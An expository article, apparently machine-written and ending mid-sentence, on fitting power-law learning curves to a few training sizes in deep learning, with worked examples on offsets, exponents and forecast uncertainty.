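# Extrapolating Learning Curves from a Few Points to Guide Design and Hyperparameter Choices in Deep Learning

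## What a learning curve is and how it is extrapolated

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how a model's error on unseen data varies with the number of examples in its training set. The error usually falls as the training set grows, steeply at first and then more slowly, and the fall is often regular enough for a short formula to describe it. Researchers use this regularity in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, where one full-sized training run can be very expensive. They train a network on a few small data sets, fit a formula to the measured errors, and extend the fitted curve to a size they have not tried. This forecast helps them decide whether a larger data set is worth buying, which network to train on it, and what settings to use.

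Hermann Ebbinghaus described the first learning curves in 1885, when he counted the repetitions a person needs to memorize longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021). Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) used extrapolation in *Learning Curves* to avoid training poor classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) on an entire large database. In *Seer*, Kadie (1995) fitted curves to forecast how many examples a learning program would need to reach a given accuracy. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) later measured the curves of deep networks in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*.

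### Definition and measurement

Take a learning algorithm A, meaning a network architecture together with the procedure and settings for training it. Give it a training set S_n of n randomly chosen examples, and it returns a model with some expected error R(A(S_n)) on new examples from the same source. Another random choice of n examples would produce a somewhat better or worse model. The learning curve therefore averages over all training sets of that size:

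e(n) = E[R(A(S_n))]

where the expectation E runs over the random training sets. This is the definition that Viering and Loog give, and they distinguish it from the curve of a single training set per size, which can stray well away from the average. For a classifier the error is normally the percentage of wrong answers. For a language model it is usually a loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the text that actually follows.

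Nobody can compute e(n) exactly, because the source of the data is unknown and there are too many possible training sets. To estimate it, researchers usually set aside a test set that no model trains on. For each training size n, they draw a random subset of n examples from the remaining data, train a model from scratch and record its error on the test set. They repeat this with other subsets of the same size and average the errors. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a large database of learning curves, used 25 random splits of each data set. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) retrained its best model on 30 random subsamples at each training size except two million and three million, where it used one each. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their training data, cut it into pieces that each were roughly twice as large as the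 one before, and scored every model on the same validation set.

A learning curve describes an algorithm with particular settings. The best hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights) can change with n, so a network tuned at only one training size may look worse than it should at the others. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, chose the initial learning rate once per curve and adapted only its schedule to each training size. Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model size at each training size. Two published curves for nominally the same network can therefore describe quite different procedures.

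### Training curves and scaling laws

Many papers on neural networks use "learning curve" to mean the plot of error or loss against steps or epochs during one training run (an epoch is one full pass through the training data). That plot is better called a training curve. It shows the effect of more computation with a fixed set of examples, whereas a learning curve shows the effect of more examples. The two can look alike, but a single run yields a whole training curve and only one point of a learning curve.

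The distinction between training steps and training examples blurs when a model sees each example once, as it can in language-model training, because both then increase together. But a snapshot from the middle of a long run is still a poor substitute for a finished shorter run, since the learning rate typically drops towards the end of training. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) fitted the loss curves in *DataDecide* only to fully trained models because intermediate snapshots would have required extra parameters to account for the learning-rate schedule.

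A scaling law is a fitted formula for loss as a function of data, model size or computation. The most popular form comes from work at DeepMind in 2022 on the language model Chinchilla:

L(N, n) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·n^(−β)

Here N is the number of weights in the model, n is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and the other letters are constants to fit. When N is fixed, the first two terms add up to a constant, and the formula becomes a learning curve in n. A scaling law in computation differs from a learning curve because the computation used in training is roughly proportional to N times n, and both usually increase when more computation is available. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that a claim about the shape of "the" learning curve is meaningless unless we know what is on the horizontal axis.

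### The power law with an offset

The formula that researchers fit most often to learning curves is

e(n) = c + a·n^(−b), with a and b greater than zero.

The offset c is the error that the curve approaches as n grows. More data can reduce the rest of the error, a·n^(−b), toward zero. Doubling the amplitude a doubles this term at every training size. The exponent b sets how fast the term shrinks, because k times as much data divides it by k^b. The formula is one of fourteen that Viering and Loog tabulate, and researchers who compared them have often preferred it. However, some curves rise with more data, and no choice of a, b and c as defined above will fit those.

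A numerical example will serve throughout. Let e(n) = 10 + 200·n^(−0.5), in percent error.

| Training size n | Removable part | Error e(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 24.1 |
| 400 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 15 |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the removable part of the error, and the error never goes below 10 percent. The exponent of 0.5 is the value that theories of generalization usually give, as Hoiem and colleagues note. The error of real networks often falls more slowly. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the removable part takes about 7 times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

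The formula also fails when the training set is too small. In the example, it would give an impossible error of 210 percent at n = 1. Hestness and colleagues describe a region of very small training sets where models do little better than guessing. The power law begins only beyond this region, so including points from it distorts the fit.

Researchers only partly understand why learning curves follow a power law. Novikov proposes a simple mechanism in which a learner handles a situation correctly after seeing it once and errs on every situation it has not seen. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), many rare situations always remain unseen, and the error follows a power law with exponent β/(1+β), which is 0.5 when β = 1. Novikov acknowledges that the mechanism leaves out generalization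 from one situation to similar ones. A network that could not generalize would be of little use, so the mechanism is better taken as an illustration than as an account of how networks learn.

### Fitting and extending the curve

Such data are usually plotted on a log-log plot, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. Without an offset, the formula becomes log e = log a − b·log n, a straight line with slope −b. With an offset c, log(e − c) is linear in log n but log e is not, so the line bends. The bend is easy to miss over a short range. In the example, doubling the data from 100 to 200 lowers the error by 19.5 percent of its value, and doubling it again lowers it by 17.2 percent, so the three points look almost straight. A straight line through them would reach 13.3 percent at n = 1,600, where the true error is 15 percent, and would keep falling towards zero.

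Least squares chooses c, a and b to minimize the sum of (e_i − c − a·n_i^(−b))² over the measured points. For any given b, this is ordinary linear regression of the errors on n^(−b), with c as the intercept and a as the slope. Hoiem and colleagues used this to fit curves by trying values of b from 0.01 to 0.99, with a mild preference for 0.5. Other researchers fit all three parameters together with a numerical routine such as Levenberg–Marquardt. A common shortcut is to take logarithms first and fit a straight line, but this ignores the offset c and changes the weight of the errors. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, advise against it because it exaggerates deviations at small values. Researchers working on large models often replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small deviations but linear for large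 ones, so one bad run affects the curve less.

If the measurements at 100, 200 and 400 examples are perfect, the calculation can be done by hand. The first doubling lowers the error by 5.86 points and the second by 4.14. The ratio of these drops is 1.414, which is 2^0.5, so b is 0.5. Each further doubling lowers the error by the previous drop divided by 1.414. These future drops add up to 10 points, and the error at 400 examples is 20 percent, so the offset is 20 − 10 = 10. The forecast for 1,600 examples is 15 percent. The extrapolation factor, which is the target size divided by the largest size in the fit, is 4.

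Measurements are noisy, and a curve that fits them closely may still forecast poorly. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the formula that best fits the observed training sizes from the one that best predicts performance at larger sizes, since the two may differ. Even within one formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found parameter values that match the data almost equally well but give widely different predictions beyond it. Researchers can check a forecast against a held-out size, a training size they measure but leave out of the fit. Hoiem and colleagues, for instance, predicted the error at 400 examples per class from models trained on 25, 50, 100 and 200. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) measured classifiers of motion-sensor data at ten training sizes, then fitted curves to the first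 two points, the first three and so on, to learn how small a pilot study could be.

### What the forecast is for

A team deciding whether to collect more data needs to know either the error at a given training size or the size that will bring the error down to a target e, which is n = (a/(e − c))^(1/b). In the running example, 12 percent error takes 10,000 examples, and 9 percent is out of reach because it is below the offset of 10. Kadie's program made such forecasts in 1995. In one case it predicted that 218 examples would give 78.8 percent accuracy and that no amount of data would give more than 86.2 percent. The accuracy measured at 218 examples was very close to the forecast. Small errors in the parameters can change the required size considerably. If the offset in the running example were 11 instead of 10, with a and b unchanged, 12 percent error would take 40,000 examples, four times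 as many.

Choosing between designs, such as architectures or ways of pretraining a network on other data, requires only the order of the candidates at the target size. If two designs will reach 15 and 16 percent, forecasts of 13 and 14 are both wrong but still lead to the right choice, while forecasts of 15.6 and 15.4 are much more accurate but lead to the wrong one. Magnusson and colleagues therefore distinguish prediction error, which measures how far a forecast lies from the observed performance, from decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the forecast ranks correctly. Designs can also be ranked without a curve by comparing them at one small size, as long as the ranking there carries over to the target.

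When choosing hyperparameters, the team wants the setting that gives the lowest error at full scale. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the best learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) for a language model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data. One way to do this is to find the best setting at each of several small sizes, fit a curve to how that setting changes with size, and extend the curve. The team may then forecast only the best setting, not the error itself. The survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer calls this "ratio optimization", in their case finding the best balance of data and model size, and treats it as a separate family from performance prediction. A small mistake in the predicted setting often raises the error only slightly, because the error changes little near a smooth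 minimum. However, the method needs many small runs, because finding the minimum at each size requires trying several settings.

### Why the points are few

Every point on a learning curve requires at least one complete training run. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) treats fitting a scaling law as a regression with few unknowns on the results of multiple expensive runs. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of processor time for their measurements. The Chinchilla study took more than 400 runs, and Li, Li and colleagues put the cost of fitting and verifying a law at industrial scale in the millions of dollars. But among the papers in the 2025 survey that report the number of points behind each fit, most used fewer than 50, with a range from four to several hundred.

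In the running example, if the compute for a run is proportional to n, single runs at 100, 200 and 400 examples use 700 units in total, against 1,600 for the run they are supposed to predict. Four runs at each size would use 2,800 units, more than training on all 1,600 examples. Extrapolation therefore saves the most compute when the forecast has to reach furthest beyond the data. Repeats are scarcest at the larger sizes, where they would help most, because larger runs take more compute and because a data set of 1,600 examples contains sixteen non-overlapping subsets of 100 but only four of 400.

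## The offset, or the error that more data does not remove

In the running example, 10 percent of the network's answers stay wrong however much data it trains on. The formula does not identify the cause, and quite different causes can flatten a learning curve in the same way. Suppose 4 percent of the test examples are mislabeled, so even a perfect classifier would have a measured error of 4 percent. Suppose also that the network is too small to represent the correct rule, and that its best possible weights would give an error of 7 percent. If the learning rate is also too high, training may never find those weights, and the error levels off at 10 percent. A learning curve describes a network together with its training procedure, so the offset includes all three effects, with 4 points from wrong labels, 3 from the network's size and 3 from the learning rate.

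The fitted offset can also be wrong because the fit includes training sets too small to follow the power law. The formula gives errors of 60, 35 and 22.5 percent at 16, 64 and 256 examples. If the network's actual error at 16 examples were 55 percent because that training set was too small, the curve through the three points would have an offset of 1.7 percent and an exponent of 0.34, even with perfect measurements. Starting the fit at 64 examples would avoid this error.

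| Error | Where it comes from | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wrong labels alone | Correcting the labels |
| 7 | Wrong labels and a network that is too small | A larger network |
| 10 | All of this and poor training | A better learning rate |
| 1.7 | A fit that includes too small a training set | A different range of training sizes |

### Cases where the cause is known

Researchers can know exactly the lowest error the data allows only when they create the data themselves. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) drew random points from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions, labeled each by which side of a plane it fell on, and flipped 20 percent of the labels, so no classifier can get below 20 percent error on new points generated the same way. They trained a linear classifier on samples of increasing size and fitted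 several formulas to its errors. The power law with an offset was accurate only when they dropped the smaller training sizes, where the curve did not yet follow a power law.

With real data, human performance can give a rough idea of the floor. Hestness and colleagues suggest measuring how often people err when given the same information as the network. If people do better, the network can probably improve. In language modeling, the floor is the unpredictability of the text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) estimated it in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* by fitting many curves, each with either the model size or the training size fixed, and taking the smallest offset. They obtained 3.18 for educational web pages and 5.40 for artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it. Their networks were small, so the estimate for real text is probably too high.

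Training networks of different sizes on the same data shows how size limits a network. When Hestness and colleagues did this with speech recordings, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while one with 87 million kept improving for longer. Label noise cannot explain why the smaller networks stopped first, because all three learned from the same recordings. Hoiem and colleagues found an even larger contrast with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The fitted offset was 78.5 percent when they froze the network's random initial weights and trained only the last layer, and 5.7 percent when they trained all the weights.

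Poor optimization can also look like an offset. In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, word-level language models began to do worse than the power law predicted once the training set reached 10 percent of a billion-word dataset, and character-level models did so at 2 percent. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed a large part of the gap. Someone who had fitted an offset to the first results would have mistaken this tuning problem for a limit on what more data could achieve.

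Some fitted offsets are negative, so they cannot be the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. Hoiem and colleagues obtained −2.2 percent for a 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, and −5.6 percent for the same architecture after pretraining on photographs of places. These values only describe how the curve bends between 25 and 400 examples per class, though the curve may still be a good guide within that range and a little beyond it.

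### Leaving the offset out

Dropping the offset, which is hard to interpret, leaves the pure power law e(n) = a·n^(−b), which has only two parameters. In the running example, fitting this law to the errors at 100 and 400 examples gives an exponent of 0.29 instead of 0.5. Under this fit, every fourfold increase in data divides the whole error by 1.5.

| Training size n | True error | Pure power law |
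|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 15 | 13.3 |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 11.3 | 5.9 |

The error forecast for 6,400 examples is already below the 10 percent that no amount of data can remove. Estimates of how much data to collect are even less accurate. The pure power law gives about 2,300 examples for an error of 12 percent, but the true number is 10,000. It also gives about 6,100 examples for an error of 9 percent, which is impossible to reach.

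It may seem odd that a smaller exponent leads to a forecast that is too optimistic. But b applies only to the removable part of the error, whereas the exponent of a pure power law applies to the whole error. On a log-log plot the whole error falls with a slope of

b·(e − c)/e

which is the exponent times the removable share of the error. In the running example this is 0.33 at 100 examples, 0.25 at 400 and 0.17 at 1,600. A pure power law has the same slope everywhere, so its exponent is roughly an average over the fitted range. That average is smaller than b, and still too steep for the larger training sizes.

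Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect on six of the Pythia language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted the loss against the number of weights, once with an offset and once without, as earlier researchers had done. Leaving the offset out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. The models differ in size, not in training data, so this is not a learning curve, but the algebra is the same. The better fit is weaker evidence for the offset than it looks, because a third parameter always improves the fit, and with six points it can improve it a lot. Forecasting the loss of a held-out model would have been a stricter test.

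Assuming the wrong offset also distorts the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted loss against computation and obtained an exponent of about 0.048 with a small offset and 0.074 with a large one.

### Comparisons of two and three parameters

The case for the offset developed slowly, partly because the first comparisons did not include it. In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) trained decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, on training sets of different sizes. According to Viering and Loog, a power law without an offset fit best on 12 of the 14 data sets, compared with a straight line, a logarithm and an exponential, each with two parameters. The result favors the power law over those three shapes but does not show whether it needs an offset.

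*Modelling Classification Performance for Large Data Sets* (Gu, Hu and Liu, 2001) extended the comparison to larger data sets, a second kind of classifier, and formulas with up to four parameters. Viering and Loog report that the power law with an offset extrapolated best overall.

Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation*, studied 96 learning curves from statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with human translations, so their curves rise toward a ceiling. In preliminary tests, two-parameter power laws and exponentials fitted too poorly, and formulas with five or more parameters overfitted. They then compared six formulas with three or four parameters by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the score at the largest training size. The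 power law with an offset missed by 0.009 BLEU on average, and an exponential with an offset missed by 0.069. One four-parameter exponential did slightly better, at 0.007, but they chose the power law as the best compromise.

Leaving out the offset can do particular harm when hyperparameters are tuned only once, as Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018) found in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*. They trained fastText, a fast document classifier, on 10 or 50 percent of a collection and on smaller subsets of that pilot data, then predicted its error after training on the full collection. When they tuned the hyperparameters on all the pilot data and reused them for every subset, the pure power law sometimes underestimated the final error dramatically, and a power law with an offset often did much better. A likely reason is that settings tuned for the whole pilot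 set are poor for small subsets, which raises the error at small sizes and makes the measured curve fall too steeply. A pure power law extends that steep fall, but an offset allows the fitted curve to level off. Such an offset partly reflects the tuning, and Johnson and colleagues made better forecasts when they tuned separately for each subset.

These comparisons mostly involve classifiers and translation systems simpler than deep networks. Still, a third parameter improves extrapolation in each comparison, at least when the fit includes enough training set sizes to estimate it.

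### Does accuracy grow with the logarithm of the data?

In 2017, Sun and colleagues at Google reported that the accuracy of image-recognition networks grew with the logarithm of the number of training images, up to 300 million, so each doubling of the data would add the same number of points. Hestness and colleagues called the conclusion curious, and Viering and Loog see little reason to believe it. Accuracy has a maximum and a logarithm grows without limit, so the relationship must fail at some size. Kolachina and colleagues had excluded logarithmic growth of BLEU scores for the same reason.

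The running example shows how soon this can matter. A logarithmic curve through the errors at 100 and 400 examples falls 5 percentage points with every doubling of the data. It predicts 10 percent error at 1,600 examples, where the true error is 15 percent, and zero error at 6,400.

Sun and colleagues may nevertheless have described their measurements correctly, because over a short enough range a power law with a small exponent b is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm. If R is the removable part of the error at training size m, then the removable part at size n is R·(n/m)^(−b). When b·ln(n/m) is small, this is close to R·(1 − b·ln(n/m)), and the two curves separate only at larger sizes. Later studies of large image collections, which Viering and Loog review, found diminishing returns, and in some of them the accuracy clearly leveled off. Viering and Loog add that the early papers on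 deep networks mostly judged the shape of the curve by eye, without comparing formulas, so a plot that appears to fit is weak evidence for a power law too.

### Networks of fixed size and networks that grow

The 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues is the best-known source of exponents for deep networks. They fitted an offset in some experiments but left it out in most, so their treatment of it is easy to misread.

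The largest training set was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For the smallest set, the team trained many versions of a network with different numbers of layers and units and kept the best. They used its size to guess which sizes would suit the next set, trained new candidates, and repeated this up to the largest set. In most cases they also searched over batch sizes and learning rates, and sometimes they repeated runs with other random seeds. They switched off regularization such as weight decay, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, because regularization could have hidden the effect of network size.

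Before using this procedure for German-to-English translation, they tested a simpler case. Theory predicted that the error of a fixed-size network would equal a constant plus a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The constant is the error at which the network runs out of capacity. They trained two networks, with 17 and 48 million weights, on every training set. This form fitted both curves with a relative error below 0.6 percent, but the exponents were 0.36 for the smaller network and 0.30 for the larger.

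They then drew a composite curve through the error of the best network at each training size. It followed a power law over a longer range, and its exponent was only 0.128.

Two invented networks illustrate the difference. The small one is the running example, and the large one has an offset of 5, an amplitude of 300 and the same exponent of 0.5.

| Training size n | Small network | Large network | Better of the two |
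|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 15 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Successive fourfold increases in data divide the small network's error by 1.5, 1.33 and 1.2, so its curve bends visibly on a log-log plot. The lower of the two networks' errors at each data size falls by factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.43, which is much closer to a straight line. Switching to the larger network lowers the offset just as the small network's offset begins to dominate its error. A curve that uses the best network at each data size can therefore look like a pure power law even though every network on it has an offset.

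If network size can vary smoothly, the composite curve touches the curve of the best network at each training size and has the same slope there. That slope is b times the removable share of the error, as derived above. For the smaller translation network, with b = 0.36, the slope equals 0.128 when 36 percent of the error is removable. The exponent 0.36 describes the removable error of a single network, while 0.128 describes the whole error of a series of networks, so the gap between them does not mean that networks learn more slowly when they are allowed to grow.

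All the other exponents in the study come from composite curves fitted without an offset.

| Task | Measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Language modeling, words | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Language modeling, characters | Loss | 0.094 |
| Image classification | First guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | All of the first five guesses wrong | 0.488 |
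| Image classification | Loss | 0.350 |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 |

Within a task, the exponents hardly changed when the team replaced the architecture or the optimizer. For example, two quite different speech networks had almost the same exponent. The best size of a network grew more slowly than the data. For word models it was proportional to about n^0.69, so with twice as much data the best network had 1.6 times as many weights.

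Hestness and colleagues expected every real curve to flatten eventually, but they observed this only in toy problems. At the largest training sizes, errors tended to lie above the power law, and the team attributed this to networks that were hard to optimize or too small. This explanation is plausible, given how much retuning helped the language models. It also makes the power law difficult to refute, because every deviation can be treated as a reason to keep tuning or enlarging the network. Viering and Loog object that the study neither tried other formulas nor analyzed how well the power law fit.

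### Why published exponents differ

Viering and Loog point out that Hoiem and colleagues found exponents of about 0.3 to 0.7, larger than the 0.07 to 0.35 of Hestness and colleagues. Hoiem and colleagues fitted an offset, which may explain the difference, but they also studied only images, kept the network fixed along each curve and often started from pretrained weights.

Their published results make it possible to isolate the effect of the offset. For each curve, they give the error at 400 examples per class and the data reliance, 2ab·n^(−b), which measures how strongly the error depends on the training size. Dividing the data reliance by twice the error gives the slope of the whole error, the quantity that a pure power law describes. Places365, in the table below, contains photographs of 365 kinds of places.

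| Network and task | Offset | Exponent | Error at 400 per class | Slope of the whole error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch, CIFAR-100 | 5.7 | 0.41 | 27.9 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 18.9 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-34 pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 15.8 | 0.73 | 18.8 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch, Places365 | 33.2 | 0.26 | 57.9 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained, Places365 | 40.9 | 0.28 | 54.0 | 0.07 |

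Across the networks in which they trained all the weights, this slope runs from about 0.07 to 0.38, nearly the same range as in the 2017 study. The curves are flatter at 400 examples than at smaller sizes, so a pure power law fitted to all the sizes would be somewhat steeper. But the average slope between 25 and 400 examples has a similar range, from about 0.09 to 0.37. Most of the contrast therefore disappears when both sets of numbers describe the whole error.

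The offset matters most for the pretrained networks. ResNet-34 has the largest exponent in the table, 0.73, but the offset makes up 84 percent of its error at 400 examples, so only the remaining 16 percent shrinks quickly as data is added. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 had exponents of 0.41 and 0.35, not far from the 0.31 that Hestness and colleagues measured for ResNets trained from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

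The exponent also depends on the choice of error measure. For the same image networks, the 2017 study found an exponent of 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right. The second value lies outside the range usually quoted from that paper. This dependence complicates comparisons with language models, whose exponents refer to loss, but it cannot explain the contrast for image classification, where both teams counted wrong first guesses.

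The exponent also varies by task. With the same pretrained ResNet-18, Hoiem and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and 0.28 on Places365. In the 2017 study, the exponents for speech were more than four times those for word prediction, with no offset in either case.

The effect of fixing the network's size is harder to isolate. In the translation experiment the exponent fell from 0.36 or 0.30 to 0.128, but the team let the networks grow and dropped the constant at the same time. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla study's results for language models against the number of training tokens, with a separate curve and offset for each model size. Most exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average was 0.41 after they removed two outliers. The exponent for the word models of 2017 was about 0.07. The two studies used different networks, texts and units of text, so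 this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a small exponent for language in a fit without an offset is not evidence that the removable part of the loss shrinks slowly.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats an exponent as a property of one model family over the fitted range. Exponents from two papers are comparable only if both fits include an offset or neither does. The papers should also use the same measure and treat network size the same way.

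Hoiem and colleagues noticed that large exponents tend to come with large offsets, and suspected that such networks stay too close to their initial weights. Fitting can produce the same pattern, because a steeper curve with a larger offset can pass through nearly the same points as a shallower curve with a smaller one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found five curves for an image network, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, that overlapped almost completely on the data used for the fit. The exponent of 0.24 fitted those data best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast for larger amounts of data. *Skaling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models, where the curve's other parameters change to compensate for a wrong offset. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that estimates of the offset varied widely from one sample of training runs to another.

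## Why a few points leave the offset uncertain

The running example has an error of 30 percent at 100 examples and 20 percent at 400. Many other curves pass through the same two points, because for any exponent b, some offset and amplitude make the curve fit both. The table compares the running example with two of these curves, one with a smaller exponent and one with a larger exponent.

| Training size n | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 (running example) | b = 0.8 |
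|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 13.4 | 15 | 16.7 |
| 6,400 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Offset | 0.6 | 10 | 15.1 |

At 200 examples, both alternatives are within half a point of the running example. The forecasts span 3.3 points at 1,600 examples and 6.6 points at 6,400, and the offsets span 14.5 points.

A researcher with measurements at 100, 200 and 400 examples would have to tell these curves apart by the measurement at 200. If the true error is 24.1 percent and the test set has 10,000 randomly chosen images, the measured error has a standard error of √(0.241·0.759/10,000), or 0.43 points. The alternatives differ from the running example by 0.34 and 0.49 points, so one measurement can hardly separate them. Scoring every model on the same images helps a little, because part of the sampling error then shifts the whole curve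 up or down without changing its shape. But the random choice of training examples adds more noise.

The method of successive drops, which recovered the running example exactly from perfect measurements, is very sensitive to such an error. If the measured error at 200 examples is too high by 0.43 points, the two drops are 5.43 and 4.57 points instead of 5.86 and 4.14, which gives an exponent of 0.25 and an offset of −4.4 percent. If it is too low by the same amount, the exponent is 0.76 and the offset is 14.7 percent. The forecast for 1,600 examples is 12.9 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

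### How the parameters compensate for one another

Measurements over a short range determine a curve's height and slope quite well but its curvature poorly, and fitting a power law with an offset requires all three. The power law's slope against the natural logarithm of n is −b·(e − c), where b is the exponent and e − c is the removable part of the error. At 200 examples, the product b·(e − c) is 7.2, 7.1 and 6.9 for the three curves in the table, although their exponents range from 0.3 to 0.8. Over a short range, a large exponent with a small removable part therefore looks almost the same as a small exponent with a large removable part, and only the curvature distinguishes them.

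If the offset in the running example rises from 10 to 11, the curve still passes through 30 percent at 100 examples and 20 percent at 400 when the exponent is 0.54 and the amplitude is 227. The new curve is only 0.07 percentage points below the old one at 200 examples, but it is 0.26 points above it at 1,600 and 0.52 points above at 6,400.

The amplitude is even harder to interpret than the offset. It is the removable error at n = 1, far below any measured size, and it is 117, 200 and 594 for the three curves. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found the same problem in language models trained with different optimizers. When each optimizer was fitted separately, the amplitudes and exponents varied together along a line on which a·n^(−b) stays constant, while the predicted curves remained similar. The paper attributes this to the form of the law and the narrow range of sizes.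 Comparing the fitted parameters is therefore of little use for judging which optimizer learns faster.

Scaling laws with separate terms for model size and data have a further ambiguity. Researchers often train every model on the same number of tokens per weight, so model size and data grow together. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that the amplitudes of the two terms are then nearly impossible to separate when their exponents are close. If the exponents are equal, the runs determine only a weighted sum of the amplitudes. They call such a law "sloppy" because very different parameter values fit the training runs equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million weights, varying tokens per weight more freely improved forecasts in 97.3 percent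 of comparisons. A learning curve has only one input, so the corresponding remedy is a wider range of training sizes.

In the example, one more measurement at 1,600 examples would be enough to tell the curves apart, because they differ there by more than four standard errors. But the forecast was supposed to make that run unnecessary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where the offset is the hardest parameter to determine because estimating it requires a large model, a large data set and long training all at once.

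### How the forecast error grows with distance

Part of the forecast error would remain even if the researcher knew the offset. The logarithm of the removable error, log(e − c), is then a straight line in x = log₂ n, and the standard formula for linear regression gives the standard error of the fitted line at any x:

s(x) = σ·√(1/m + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

Here m is the number of training sizes, x̄ is the mean of their logarithms, and σ is the error of one measurement as a fraction of the removable error. With four sizes, each double the last, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400, the distances from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 doublings, and their squares add up to 5. Two doublings beyond the data, at 1,600 examples, the distance is 3.5 and the standard error is σ·√(0.25 + 12.25/5), or 1.6σ. The standard error is 2.5σ four doublings beyond the data, at 6,400 examples, and at most 0.84σ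 within the data.

These errors are relative to the removable part, which shrinks as they grow. If σ is 3 percent, or 0.43 of the 14.1 points that are removable at 200 examples, the forecast error at 1,600 examples is 4.9 percent of 5 points, or 0.25 points. At 6,400 examples it is 7.5 percent of 2.5 points, or 0.19 points. A researcher who knew the offset could therefore extrapolate a long way without losing accuracy in percentage points.

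The fit is much less certain when it must also estimate the offset. The next table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for least-squares fits to the same four sizes, with an error of 0.43 points in every measurement.

| Forecast for | Offset known | Offset fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 examples | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,600 examples | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 6,400 examples | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited data | 0 | 3.8 |

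The figures depend on the power law being correct, and they use a linear approximation, which hides the asymmetry of the real errors. An exponent that is too small can push the offset far below zero, while one that is too large can raise it only to about the last measured error. The comparison still shows where the growing forecast error comes from. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* likewise separates the uncertainty of the slope, which grows with the logarithm of the distance, from the additional uncertainty of a fitted floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that comparing models by extrapolating far enough beyond the data amounts to comparing their estimated offsets.

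### Searching for every good fit

A fitting program normally returns one set of parameters, so its user never sees the alternatives. The standard procedure for fitting scaling laws starts a local optimizer from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei object that this doesn't guarantee finding the best fit or show how many different fits are almost as good. They call the second problem the "Rashomon effect", a name they borrow from the statistician Leo Breiman.

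Their alternative is branch and bound, a method that searches a whole region of parameters by ruling out parts of it. They first rewrite the curve as

e(n) = c + C·r^(ln(n/n_min))

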